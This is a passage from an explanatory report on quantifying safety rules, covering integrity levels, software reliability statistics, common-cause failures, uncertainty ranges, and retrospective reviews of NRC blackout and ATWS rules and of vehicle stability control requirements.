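Engineers find the level they need by working backwards from a tolerable risk, such as the legal cap of 0.0002 accidents a year. To meet that cap, the second barrier could fail at most 2% of the time. That is a risk reduction factor of 50, which falls in level 1.

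Each level spans a factor of ten, so the barrier stays in level 1 when its failure rate falls from 5% to 2%, even though that change prevents 60% of accidents. A law that just required level 1 would guarantee only that the barrier fails less than 10% of the time, so a cautious analyst would enter a failure probability of 0.1.

For hardware, the probability of failure on demand depends on how often faults develop and how long they stay hidden. Suppose the second barrier develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average and staff test it once a year. A fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the barrier is out of action about 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4% if they found every fault. But if the monthly test finds only 70% of faults and the other 30% persist until a yearly overhaul, the figure is about 1.8%, close to the 2% that the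 regulator hoped for. Most of that comes from faults the test can't find, so testing weekly would lower it only slightly. The 61508 Association's workshop *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) teaches engineers to include imperfect testing and common-cause failures in such calculations.

AI developers usually report accuracy instead, which is hard to compare with railway integrity levels because accuracy is a share of decisions and the levels are failure rates per hour. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, contrasts the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the failure rates that integrity levels allow, and gives this as a reason railways don't yet use AI for tasks like detecting obstacles on the track. A detector that is 99% accurate and makes one decision an hour would be wrong 0.01 times an hour, a million times the upper limit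 for level 4. Not every error is dangerous, but a real detector also makes far more than one decision an hour.

### The dispute over software

Applying these figures to software is controversial. Hardware wears out, so identical pumps fail at different times and engineers can measure how often. A software fault is in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly use a shared variable at the same time. Only a design change removes a fault like that, and Khlaaf argues that measuring software as if it failed randomly doesn't help engineers find such faults.

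According to Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced integrity levels because people thought that nobody could put probabilities on design faults. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels. Each level then stood for both a target failure rate and a set of recommended programming methods. Bishop found no technical basis for assuming that the methods achieve the target.

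Bishop proposed counting faults instead. If a program contains N dangerous faults, has run for T hours in realistic testing, and its developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, then its rate of dangerous failure is at most N / (e × T), where e is about 2.718. With 10,000 hours of testing, level 1 allows an average of at most 0.27 dangerous faults, and level 4 allows at most 0.0003. The level 1 limit means there is at least a 73% chance that the program has no dangerous faults.

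Bishop then applied the formula to a real system of 200,000 lines that its developers had built with level 1 methods. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous ones remained. After 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gave a lower bound of only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, while level 1 requires at least 100,000. The system went on to run for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the bound may have been pessimistic, but 3,000 hours is too short to show that the system reached level 1. The system was still acceptable because other safeguards limited the harm it could do. The bound was low largely because the system was so big. The same methods leave roughly the same number of faults per thousand lines, and Bishop calculated that a program of 10,000 lines could have met the target.

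Others try to measure the failure rate directly. They treat software failures as random because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will arrive. If a program fails with probability p on each demand (each time it has to act), the chance that it works n times in a row is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when n is 3/p. After that many successes in a row, an analyst can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates that showing a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 demands without a failure. For a continuously running program, showing fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures an hour takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years.

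These figures hold only if the testers notice every failure and the program's future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as its past ones. A hidden difference between past and future inputs can easily matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

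In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that real software seldom meets the conditions. A program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016, run perfectly for 35,040 hours, and fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each wouldn't reveal the fault unless one of them ran on a leap day. Industry standards also differ. IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing of software, while DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, warns against using its software levels as failure rates.

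Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, defend probabilities on different grounds, arguing that they are the natural way to express people's uncertainty about whether a program is safe. They count it as a benefit of the method that an honest calculation may show nobody has good reason to be confident in a failure rate of one in a billion. They also found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what a developer is entitled to claim after following a level's recommended practices.

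Both camps agree that good practice alone does not establish a failure rate, though they disagree about testing. If a law requires developers to use level 3 methods, an analyst still needs evidence about the particular program before entering 0.001 in the event tree. Without that evidence, they need a wide range.

Machine learning makes the question harder to ignore. Engineers who assess civil aircraft set upper limits on the probability of dangerous events and divide these among hardware components only. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) predicts that they will need such limits for learned components too. These components at least have measured error rates, but the rates apply only to inputs like those in the test, and Daniels and Tudor doubt that this condition is met. Khlaaf thinks hardware methods suit machine learning even less than they suit ordinary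 software.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The new edition separates the level a safety function needs from the quality of development a component has achieved, two of the things Bishop complained that engineers confused. Draft text published by BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard on its own to one class of AI software, and to another class only together with extra requirements from a separate specification.

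### Barriers that fail together

Suppose an accident happens only if three barriers fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A shared cause, such as bad maintenance in the earlier Bayesian network, can make this figure too low. Often the analyst can't list the shared causes and has to estimate their combined effect.

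The usual method is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction of each barrier's failures, β, comes from causes that disable every barrier. If β is 10%, each barrier's 10% failure probability divides into 1% from shared causes and 9% from its own:

probability that all three fail ≈ 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0107

The barriers fail together about 1.1% of the time, eleven times the rate calculated by assuming independence, even though 90% of each barrier's failures are independent of the others.

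Shared failures change which rules are worth having. Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind would cut the risk by 90% if the barriers were independent. If 10% of each barrier's failures are shared (β = 10%), it would cut the risk by about 6%, because the shared failures would disable the new barrier too. A rule that halved β, perhaps by requiring equipment from different manufacturers, would cut the risk by 45% without adding any barriers.

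Evidence on β is scarce. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guidance on modelling these failures to the *Reactor Safety Study*. For a long time, the oil and gas industry relied on nuclear figures and expert judgement. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues checked these figures against experience in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). The team, mostly at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with staff to identify those with a shared cause.

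| Equipment | β in the 2013 industry handbook | β suggested by the maintenance reports |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% |

Shared failures were thus two to four times as common as engineers had assumed. If three barriers each fail 10% of the time, raising β from 5% to 12% increases the chance that all three fail from 0.6% to 1.3%. The figures also varied a lot between installations, and some installations had no shared failures in certain kinds of equipment. Hauge and colleagues therefore supplied checklists for adjusting β to local conditions such as corrosion, staff training and maintenance routines.

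The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every barrier. In this example, a cause that disabled two of the three barriers would do no harm, but if the analyst included it in β, the model would treat it as disabling all three. More elaborate models distinguish these cases but need more data.

Software barriers can fail together even when different people write them. In a 1986 experiment that Daniels and Tudor describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had separate programmers write programs to the same requirements. Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than expected by chance. A later analysis of the same data estimated that three programs voting on each answer would still be five to nine times as reliable as a single one, though this is a much smaller gain than three independent programs would give.

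### Ranges instead of single numbers

Every estimate so far has used a single number for each input. Analysts who are unsure of an input can instead give it a low, a most likely and a high value (a three-point estimate), and then work out how uncertain the answer is.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a version for AI from SaferAI. Experts give a best guess, low and high values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The team then fits a smooth curve to these answers. For probabilities it uses the Beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attacks or the cost of each, it uses the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution stretched between a chosen minimum and maximum. Its mean is a weighted average:

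mean = (low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6

The mean can be well below the most likely value. Suppose the analyst still thinks that the fractions in the 65% estimate are the most likely ones but admits that each could be much worse and only a little better. They choose a PERT distribution for each fraction:

| Input | Low | Most likely | High | Mean | Cut in risk if only this input is low | Cut if only this input is high |
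|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 49% | 73% |
| Compliance | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 36% | 68% |
| Efficacy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 22% | 68% |

If the inputs are independent, the average cut is the product of the three means, which is 53%. The rule leaves 47% of the risk instead of 35%, or a third more, even though the analyst's best guess for each input hasn't changed.

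The cut is 9% with every input at its low value and 81% with every input at its high value. This range is too wide to be useful, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. A better method is Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws one value for each input from its distribution, calculates the cut, and repeats this thousands of times. Here the results would average 53% with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

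A sensitivity analysis then shows which input causes most of the spread. The last two columns of the table are a simple version. If a trial established the efficacy exactly, the standard deviation would fall from 9 points to 6. Establishing the coverage exactly would only reduce it to 8, so a regulator with money for one study should spend it on efficacy. Murray and colleagues recommend using sensitivity analysis this way to decide where more research would help most.

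Sampling compliance and efficacy separately makes the spread of results too narrow if a shared cause, such as an underfunded inspectorate, would reduce both. Murray and colleagues partly address this by taking all the values for one run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's low figures stay together. They acknowledge other gaps, such as the lack of a link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, though easier attacks would probably attract more people. Their model also describes uncertainty about averages, so it probably underestimates the risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm.

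### When people respond to the rule

In the basic formula, a rule can only reduce risk or leave it unchanged, because all three fractions lie between 0 and 1. The EPA explicitly defines its own measure so that it cannot be below zero. But firms and workers may respond to a rule in ways that undo some of its effect or even raise the total risk. To allow for this, the analyst has to add terms to the formula.

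Evasion means that a firm covered by the rule escapes it, for instance by splitting a large plant into two small ones that fall below the size limit. If firms responsible for a quarter of the covered risk evade the rule and their risk stays as high as before, the reduction in risk falls from 65% to 49%. Evasion alone can't raise risk above its level without the rule, because even if every firm escaped, nothing would change.

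Relocation can reduce a rule's benefit or even make the rule increase total risk. Suppose a fifth of the covered activity moves to places without the rule. If it is as dangerous there as it was before, the rule still cuts total risk by 52%. If it is three times as dangerous, because the new places also lack trained staff and fire brigades, the cut is 20%. Above about 4.2 times, the rule increases total risk. At five times, total risk rises by 12% even though accidents at the covered sites fall by 85%, so a regulator who counted only those accidents would wrongly conclude that the rule had greatly reduced risk.

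Greater exposure means that people do more of an activity, or do it less carefully, because the rule has made it safer. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, for example. If covered activity grows by 30%, the cut in total risk falls only from 65% to 60%. This rule removes 81% of the covered risk, so it still lowers total risk unless exposure grows more than fivefold. If a rule removes only 20%, a 25% increase in exposure cancels the benefit. Weak rules are therefore the most likely to backfire, and analysts can use accident records to estimate how strongly people respond.

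Compliance can also decay as inspectors move on, equipment wears out and new staff go untrained. The EPA's list of factors that influence effectiveness includes controls that degrade even with proper attention. If compliance starts at 90% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it is 53% after five years, and the cut shrinks from 65% to 38%.

One formula can hold all four responses:

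residual risk / baseline risk = (1 − c) + c × [v + r × m + (1 − v − r) × (1 + g) × (1 − k × f)]

Here c is coverage, k is compliance in the year in question and f is efficacy. Of the covered risk, a share v evades the rule and a share r moves to places m times as dangerous. Exposure grows by a fraction g among those who remain. With no evasion, relocation or extra exposure, the formula reduces to the basic one.

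Several mild responses can together remove much of a standard's effect. If 10% of the covered risk evades the rule, another 10% moves to places twice as dangerous, exposure grows by 20%, and compliance has been decaying for three years at the rate above, the 65% cut shrinks to about 25%.

Two responses can also combine to reverse a rule's effect, even if neither would do so alone. Suppose nobody evades the rule or relocates, but exposure grows by 30% and stays there while compliance decays by a tenth each year. The rule cuts risk by 60% at first. By the twelfth year, only a quarter of the required work is still happening but exposure has not fallen, so total risk is slightly higher than it would have been without the rule.

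## A nuclear rule tested against its forecast

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most of the pumps that remove the heat run on alternating current. A station blackout is the loss of both sources of that current, the grid and the plant's own diesel generators. American regulators once considered this "incredible", according to the NRC, so designers did not have to plan for it.

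Regulators changed their minds about blackouts for two reasons. The *Reactor Safety Study* found that blackouts could be an important part of the risk at one of the two plants it modelled. Then, over years of operation, many plants lost grid power, backup generators often failed to start in tests, and a few plants briefly lost both sources of power. In 1988 the NRC adopted the station blackout rule, which requires every reactor to keep its core cool through a blackout of a specified length. The NRC had published a numerical forecast of the rule's effect, and about twelve years later it checked the result against it.

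### The forecast

The forecast was about core damage frequency, the expected number of times per reactor-year that the fuel overheats badly enough to be damaged. This measure stops short of harm to people, because the containment building may still hold the radioactivity in. For blackouts it is roughly a product of three factors:

core damage frequency = frequency of losing the grid × probability that the emergency generators fail × probability that power returns too late

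The last factor depends on how long a plant can cope without alternating current. Some pumps run on the reactor's steam, but their controls usually need batteries, which run down within hours.

The rule names four risk factors: how many spare generators a plant has, how reliable they are, how often the site loses grid power, and how long the power will probably take to return. In *Evaluation of Station Blackout Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants* (1988), Baranowsky estimated core damage frequency for different combinations of these factors and different coping times. The NRC used this work to draw up a table of required coping times, from 2 to 16 hours. At a typical site, a plant that needs one of its two generators must cope for 4 hours if each generator fails at most 2.5% of the time, and for 8 hours if the failure rate is between 2.5% and 5%. If the rate is above 5%, the plant should improve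 its generators.

Rubin, in *Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout* (1988), applied these estimates to 100 reactors. For the baseline, Rubin assumed that every plant could cope for exactly two hours. The residual risk was the estimate for the same plant with its required coping time. Rubin gives three examples, with core damage frequencies per 100,000 reactor-years:

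| Generators needed | Failure rate of each | Required coping time | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 2.5% | 4 hours | 3.9 | 1.8 | 54% |
| Two of three | 5% | 8 hours | 9.0 | 0.6 | 93% |
| One of three | 2.5% | 4 hours | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |

Only the coping time changes in these examples. Across all 100 reactors, the average fell from 4.2 to 1.6 per 100,000 reactor-years, a cut of 2.6, or 62%. The calculation assumed full compliance.

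Rubin expected the reactors to run for another 25 years. Over that time the forecast implies 0.105 core-damage accidents without the rule and 0.04 with it. The chance of no such accident is therefore 90% without the rule and 96% with it, so nobody could test the forecast by counting accidents.

To weigh the benefit against the cost, Rubin converted the accidents the rule would prevent into person-rem, a unit that adds up the radiation doses of everyone exposed. An average accident of this kind would give people within 50 miles about 2 million person-rem. The rule would therefore avert about 145,000 person-rem for $61.5 million, or 2,400 person-rem per million dollars, with an uncertainty range of 700 to 5,000.

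### The review

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003) compared the forecast with what followed:

| Measure | Forecast | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency after the rule, per 100,000 reactor-years | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Reduction from the baseline of 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Plants that modified equipment | 39 | 72 |
| Cost | $61.5 million | $187 million |
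| Dose averted | 145,000 person-rem | 178,000 person-rem |
| Dose averted per million dollars | 2,400 person-rem | 954 person-rem |

The riskiest plants seemed to have improved most. Rubin had estimated that 23 plants were above 5 per 100,000 before the rule and expected five to remain there, but the review found one. All 108 plants in the review could now cope for four or eight hours, and the NRC concluded that the rule was effective and its cost reasonable.

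The cost was higher mainly because plants added 19 power supplies that the forecast had not included. The NRC priced each at about what one plant, Davis-Besse, had paid for a generator, for a total of $237 million. It then subtracted $50 million because a plant with a spare generator can keep running longer while it repairs another.

It is less clear than the review suggests that the rule was worth $187 million. Rubin had used a threshold of $1,000 per person-rem, so a rule had to avert at least 1,000 person-rem per million dollars. This rule's figure was 954, slightly below the threshold. The NRC called the cost reasonable partly because 954 was within the forecast's wide range. Subtracting from the cost the $38 million that Rubin expected plants to save on clean-up and replacement power would raise the figure to about 1,200. But an earlier NRC calculation, using another method, had put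 it at only 211. In that calculation, about 70% of reactors exceeded 1,000, but a few very expensive plants pulled the average down.

In *Draft Report, “Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule”* (2000), a letter to the NRC's staff, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards argued that critics should not blame the rule for improvements beyond its minimum requirements. That seems fair, but then the rule should not get credit for the risk those improvements removed either.

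### What individual changes contributed

Some plants ran their own risk models with and without a particular change. Each percentage below is the reduction in a plant's total core damage frequency, not just the part caused by blackouts.

| Plant | Change | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi | Connection between alternating-current supplies | 49% |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, unit 2 | Extra generator for the site | 43–47% |
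| Calvert Cliffs | Two extra generators | 24% |
| Turkey Point | Two extra generators | 20% |
| Monticello | Procedure for switching off equipment to save the batteries | 17% |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, unit 1 | Battery life extended from 2 to 4 hours | 16% |

A written procedure cut risk at Monticello by almost as large a percentage as two new generators did at Turkey Point. How much a change helps depends heavily on what else can go wrong at the plant. Turkey Point's new generators and connections cut the calculated risk of a blackout after a grid failure by a factor of about 260, but they did little about the other accidents that made up most of the plant's risk.

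These reductions are still calculated, but they are better evidence than the industry-wide cut of 3.2 because each compares two results from the same model, so errors common to both cancel.

Turkey Point also provided some evidence from a real emergency. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew cut the Florida plant off from the grid, and water damage disabled five of its backup generators. Four safety generators, two of them added because of the rule, carried the load. After three and a half days, one of the two older generators stopped for two and a half hours. Without the new generators, the other older one would have had to carry 19% more than its rated load, and the NRC thought it would most likely have failed unless operators quickly switched equipment off. The rule probably prevented a blackout, but it may not have prevented a meltdown, because a plant that could cope with a blackout for four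 hours would have had time to restart the stopped generator.

### Where the 1.0 came from

The review's figure of 1.0 is an average of estimates from the plants' own risk models, most of them from the early 1990s, rather than an observed result. The 4.2 is Rubin's estimate from 1988. The reduction of 3.2 is therefore the difference between two sets of models, and it includes every change in method and data between them as well as any effect of the rule. Some of the later models didn't include the rule. An earlier NRC study had found that the models for 56 plants took account of it, while for the other 51 they did not or it was unclear whether they did.

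The baseline may also have been too high. Rubin assumed that no plant could cope for more than two hours, yet expected most plants to reach four hours without major new equipment. Some plants may already have had suitable procedures and training, since the NRC had asked for them in 1981. If a plant could already cope for four hours, moving it from the two-hour estimate to the four-hour one lowered the calculated risk without changing the actual risk.

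The size of the reduction depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Baranowsky's work, which Rubin used, put the blackout risk at a typical plant at about 1.0 per 100,000 reactor-years. With that as the baseline, a later figure of 1.0 would show no reduction. This doesn't prove that the rule achieved nothing, because a few dangerous plants can pull the average for all plants above the figure for a typical one.

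The plants' models had their own errors. When the NRC compared their assumed rates of grid loss with the record from 1968 to 1996, it found that eight plants might have understated the rate by factors of 2 to 39. If a reported 0.5 per 100,000 were understated tenfold, the true figure would be 5. But most plants had assumed that their generators were less reliable than they turned out to be. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected more broadly that the industry's risk assessments assume that ageing does no damage, that reactor vessels never fail, and that workers make far fewer mistakes than they really do.

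### Diesel generators in practice

Generator failures, unlike core damage, are common enough to count. Before the rule, 11 of 78 plants had generators that worked less than 95% of the time on average. Afterwards, 3 of 102 did. Only 11 of the 78 plants had run formal reliability programmes before the rule, and every plant had one afterwards.

This is an observed improvement, but maintenance reduced it. A generator can't start while it is taken apart for maintenance, and plants had more generators out of service while the reactor was running than the rule's guidance had assumed. Of 44 plants that had committed to 97.5% reliability, about 36 achieved it if the NRC ignored maintenance and only 8 if it included maintenance. A fall from 97.5% to 95% could add 1.0 or more per 100,000 reactor-years to the blackout risk at about 60 plants, which is a large part of the 3.2 reduction the rule was supposed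 to achieve.

The rule may have encouraged some of this downtime. Davis-Besse used its new generator to justify taking each of its older ones out of service for seven days at a time instead of three, and North Anna went from three days to fourteen. The review counted this flexibility as a $50 million benefit, but longer outages also offset some of the safety gained from the new generators.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that incorrect reliability calculations were reducing the rule's gains. Some plants left out maintenance time, and some left out failures of supporting equipment, such as the device that connects loads to a generator in the right order. The tests were also too easy. At two plants, generators passed at least 99% of their latest tests and real demands, but their reliability was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when the NRC counted only realistic tests and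 real emergencies.

### The picture in 2005

A blackout across the north-east of the country on 14 August 2003 cut grid power to nine reactors, and the NRC decided to estimate the risk again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (2005), mainly the work of Idaho National Laboratory, used standardised models of all 103 operating plants and data centred on about 2000. It put the average core damage frequency from blackouts at 0.30 per 100,000 years of reactor operation, less than a third of the earlier review's figure:

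0.036 grid losses a year × 0.0015 × 0.055 = 0.0000030

Blackouts now made up about 18% of the plants' estimated core damage frequency from the causes in the models.

To find out why the estimate had fallen, the researchers ran the new models with older data. With Baranowsky's figures for grid losses, recovery times and generators, the result was 1.1. With the same old grid data but current generator data, it was 0.35. Better generators therefore explain nearly all of this difference. Plants lost the grid less often than before, but the outages lasted longer, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

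This is evidence in favor of the rule, which required plants to keep their generators reliable, but it doesn't show that the rule caused the improvement. Other equipment improved too. The steam-driven pumps that work during a blackout failed about 8% of the time around 1980 and 2% around 2000. The rule applied to every plant, so there was no comparison group. The NRC's earlier review also reported no year-by-year trend in generator performance between 1987 and 1998. If the rule had been the main cause, an improvement should have appeared in those years, unless plants had already acted before the rule took effect.

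Doubling the generators' unreliability raised the new estimate from 0.30 to 0.82, because most plants have at least two generators and the chance that both fail rises faster than the chance that one does. From May to September, when plants lose grid power more often, the estimate was 0.62. The researchers gave a range from about 0.001 to 1.1 to account for differences between plants and uncertainty in the data. Most of their generator data came from tests. Generators seemed to perform somewhat worse in the few real emergencies, but with only six failures the researchers couldn't be sure.

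### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its diesel generators. Power stayed off for days, and three reactors melted down.

The 2005 estimate included storms that brought down the grid but excluded earthquakes, fires and floods at the plant. Fukushima is therefore no reason to change the 0.30, but it showed how much risk that figure could omit when a common-cause failure disables both the grid and the generators.

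Smaller versions of the problem had already occurred at American plants. Hurricane Andrew cut Turkey Point off from the grid and disabled five generators. The NRC's review found that restoring the grid after a hurricane could take four and a half days, while the rule required plants to cope for hours. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear "Station Blackout"* asked how plants could make a meltdown less likely if the batteries ran out before the power came back, which a limited coping time doesn't address.

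After the accident, a senior NRC official said the agency would review whether the country's 104 reactors could cope with blackouts, according to *Long outages pose risk to U.S. reactors*, an Associated Press investigation republished by Electricity Forum. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool through a long loss of alternating current after an extreme natural event. In effect, the agency had decided that the 1988 rule was inadequate for such events, though not necessarily for ordinary blackouts.

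### A second rule and its review

The NRC also reviewed a 1984 rule about reactors that fail to shut down. When something goes wrong, such as a loss of cooling water to the steam generators, a protection system normally drops or drives control rods into the core to stop the reaction. In 1980 many rods failed to go in fully at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and in 1983 the automatic system failed at Salem in New Jersey. The rule required backup equipment, which varied with the reactor's design. The NRC also recommended, but did not require, that plants reduce the number of automatic shutdowns and run programmes to keep the protection system reliable.

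The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) found that the calculated risk was far below the forecast for all four makes of reactor. The figures are again per 100,000 reactor-years, and the commission's goal was 1.0 or less.

| Reactor maker | Forecast | Review |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Westinghouse | 0.58 | 0.05 |
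| Combustion Engineering | 2.2 | 0.028 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 2.2 | 0.013 |

Each figure is the number of automatic shutdowns a year, times the probability that the protection system fails, times the probability that the backup measures fail. For General Electric reactors, the calculation went from 4.3 × 0.000012 × 0.23 to 0.5 × 0.0000058 × 0.36. Most of the improvement came from having fewer automatic shutdowns, while the probability that the backup measures fail rose.

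Observed automatic shutdowns fell about eightfold, but plants made this reduction in response to a recommendation, not the mandate. They also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since each day of lost output cost about $500,000. The average had already fallen from six a year in 1980 to four in 1983, before the rule. Crediting the whole improvement to the required equipment would badly overstate the mandate's effect.

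The review estimated the cost at $166 million, compared with a forecast of $354 million. Both totals included the same $142 million for installing and running the equipment, so the entire difference came from fewer reactor shutdowns caused by false alarms.

The middle factor was the hardest to estimate. The review's main figures came from modelling the protection system's components with data from 1984 to 1995, which excluded both earlier failures. Counting failures of the whole system over its full history gave a much higher probability:

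| Reactor maker | Component model | Failures counted |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 0.000021 | 0.000098 (1 in 10,182 demands) |
| General Electric | 0.0000058 | 0.00012 (1 in 8,119 demands) |

With the counted figure, the risk at General Electric reactors would be about 2.2 per 100,000 reactor-years, above both the forecast and the NRC's goal. Westinghouse reactors would still meet the goal, at 0.23. The counted figure may overstate the risk at plants that fixed the problem after a failure, but their later record is too short to show that they did. General Electric reactors had about 2,900 more demands without a failure by 1995. Like failure-free runs in software testing, that record supports only a claim that the system fails less than about once in 950 demands, while the component model's figure is about once in 170,000.

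The last factor was uncertain too. At General Electric reactors, operators may have only minutes to start injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons and stops the reaction. In the models for 33 plants, the assumed chance that operators would fail to do so ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5. The NRC saw no good reason for such a wide range, since the plants had similar designs, procedures and training.

Plants were also changing in ways the original analysis had not foreseen. Some used fuel that let them run longer between refuellings but made the reaction slow down less as the water heated up, which would raise the pressure after a failed shutdown. The analysis assumed that the pressure at Westinghouse reactors could exceed the safe limit during 1% of each fuel cycle. The review calculated that if this grew to 40%, the risk would rise to 0.43 per 100,000 reactor-years, more than eight times its main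 estimate. Longer use had also distorted some fuel assemblies, so that control rods went in slowly or stopped partway. Nobody had considered this kind of failure when the NRC wrote the rule.

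## What accident and injury records show

The reviews of nuclear rules mostly compared one model's output with another's, because the accidents were too rare to count. Car crashes and workplace injuries are common enough that researchers can estimate a rule's effect from what happened afterward. They still have to estimate what would have happened without the rule, which they do in four main ways.

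### Four research designs

A before-and-after comparison assumes that injuries would have stayed the same without the rule. Suppose plants covered by a new rule had 100 injuries in the year before it and 70 in the year after. That is a 30% fall, but injuries may have been falling already, or a recession may have cut production. Regulators also tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Changes in reporting can hide a real effect. If the rule makes firms record injuries more carefully, the recorded number can rise even when fewer workers are hurt.

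A comparison group helps with the first two problems. If injuries at similar plants outside the rule fell by 10% over the same period, the covered plants would probably have had about 90 injuries without the rule. The estimated effect of the rule is then a fall from 90 to 70, or 22%. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. It overstates the rule's benefit if dangerous work moves from covered plants to uncovered ones, because injuries then rise in the comparison group.

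States sometimes adopt a rule at different times, as American states did with seat-belt laws from 1984 onwards. A national change, such as a jump in petrol prices, affects every state in the same year, so researchers are unlikely to mistake it for the effect of laws that started in different years. But states choose when to act, and a state might pass a law just as its public is turning against dangerous driving. The usual calculation also uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones. *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that this biases the results if a law's effect grows over time. The early states are still improving because of their own laws, which makes the late states' improvement look too small.

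A randomised trial avoids these biases because it assigns the rule or the inspection to sites at random. The results can still mislead if firms in the control group hear about the inspections and improve their safety too. They also apply directly only to the kinds of firm in the trial.

Most American vehicle standards apply to every new car in the country from a set date, so the last three designs don't suit them. Evaluators instead use crashes that the new equipment should not affect as the comparison.

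### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle standards, required it on new cars and light trucks. Most manufacturers had to comply fully by September 2011.

Carmakers had already added the system to some models, so NHTSA could compare the same model with and without it. Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, later repeated the comparison with much more data: 59 models of car and 54 of light truck (pickups, SUVs and vans), with up to three model years on each side of the change. The cars were in 353 fatal rollovers without the system and 98 with it. Part of that difference arose because the data contained fewer cars with the system. Kahane therefore divided by the number of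 fatal crashes in which stability control should hardly matter, such as those where another vehicle hit the car from behind. There were 1,437 of these without the system and 986 with it:

(98 / 986) ÷ (353 / 1,437) = 0.40

Rollovers fell by 60% relative to the control crashes. Comparing neighbouring model years leaves little time for other changes to a car, but some still occurred. Many light trucks gained stability control and rollover air-bag curtains at the same time, so Kahane left 19 of the 54 truck models out of the rollover analysis.

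NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) used efficacy figures from the same kind of comparison. The table shows percentage cuts in fatal crashes, with 90% confidence intervals for the 2007 figures and 95% intervals for the later ones. The two studies defined rollovers slightly differently.

| Fatal crashes | Used in 2007 | Measured by 2014 |
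|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle, cars | 35 (20–51) | 38 (30–45) |
| Single-vehicle, light trucks | 67 (55–78) | 56 (50–61) |
| Rollovers, cars | 69 (52–87) | 60 (49–68) |
| Rollovers, light trucks | 88 (81–95) | 74 (68–79) |
| Driver at fault in a multi-vehicle crash, light trucks | 38 (16–60) | 16 (8–24) |

The figure for all single-vehicle car crashes was close, but the truck figures were all too high, the last by more than double. NHTSA had warned that its early data came mainly from luxury cars and a small sample of SUVs. Even the estimate for cars took time to settle. A 2011 evaluation put it at 55%, and more data later brought it back down.

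Laboratory results are a poor substitute for crash records in estimating how many crashes electronic stability control prevents. NHTSA cites an experiment in which 120 people drove a simulator through three staged emergencies. They lost control in 50 of 180 trials without the system and 6 of 180 with it, a reduction of 88%. But real crashes also involve drivers who fall asleep or leave the road for other reasons that better control of a skid can't prevent.

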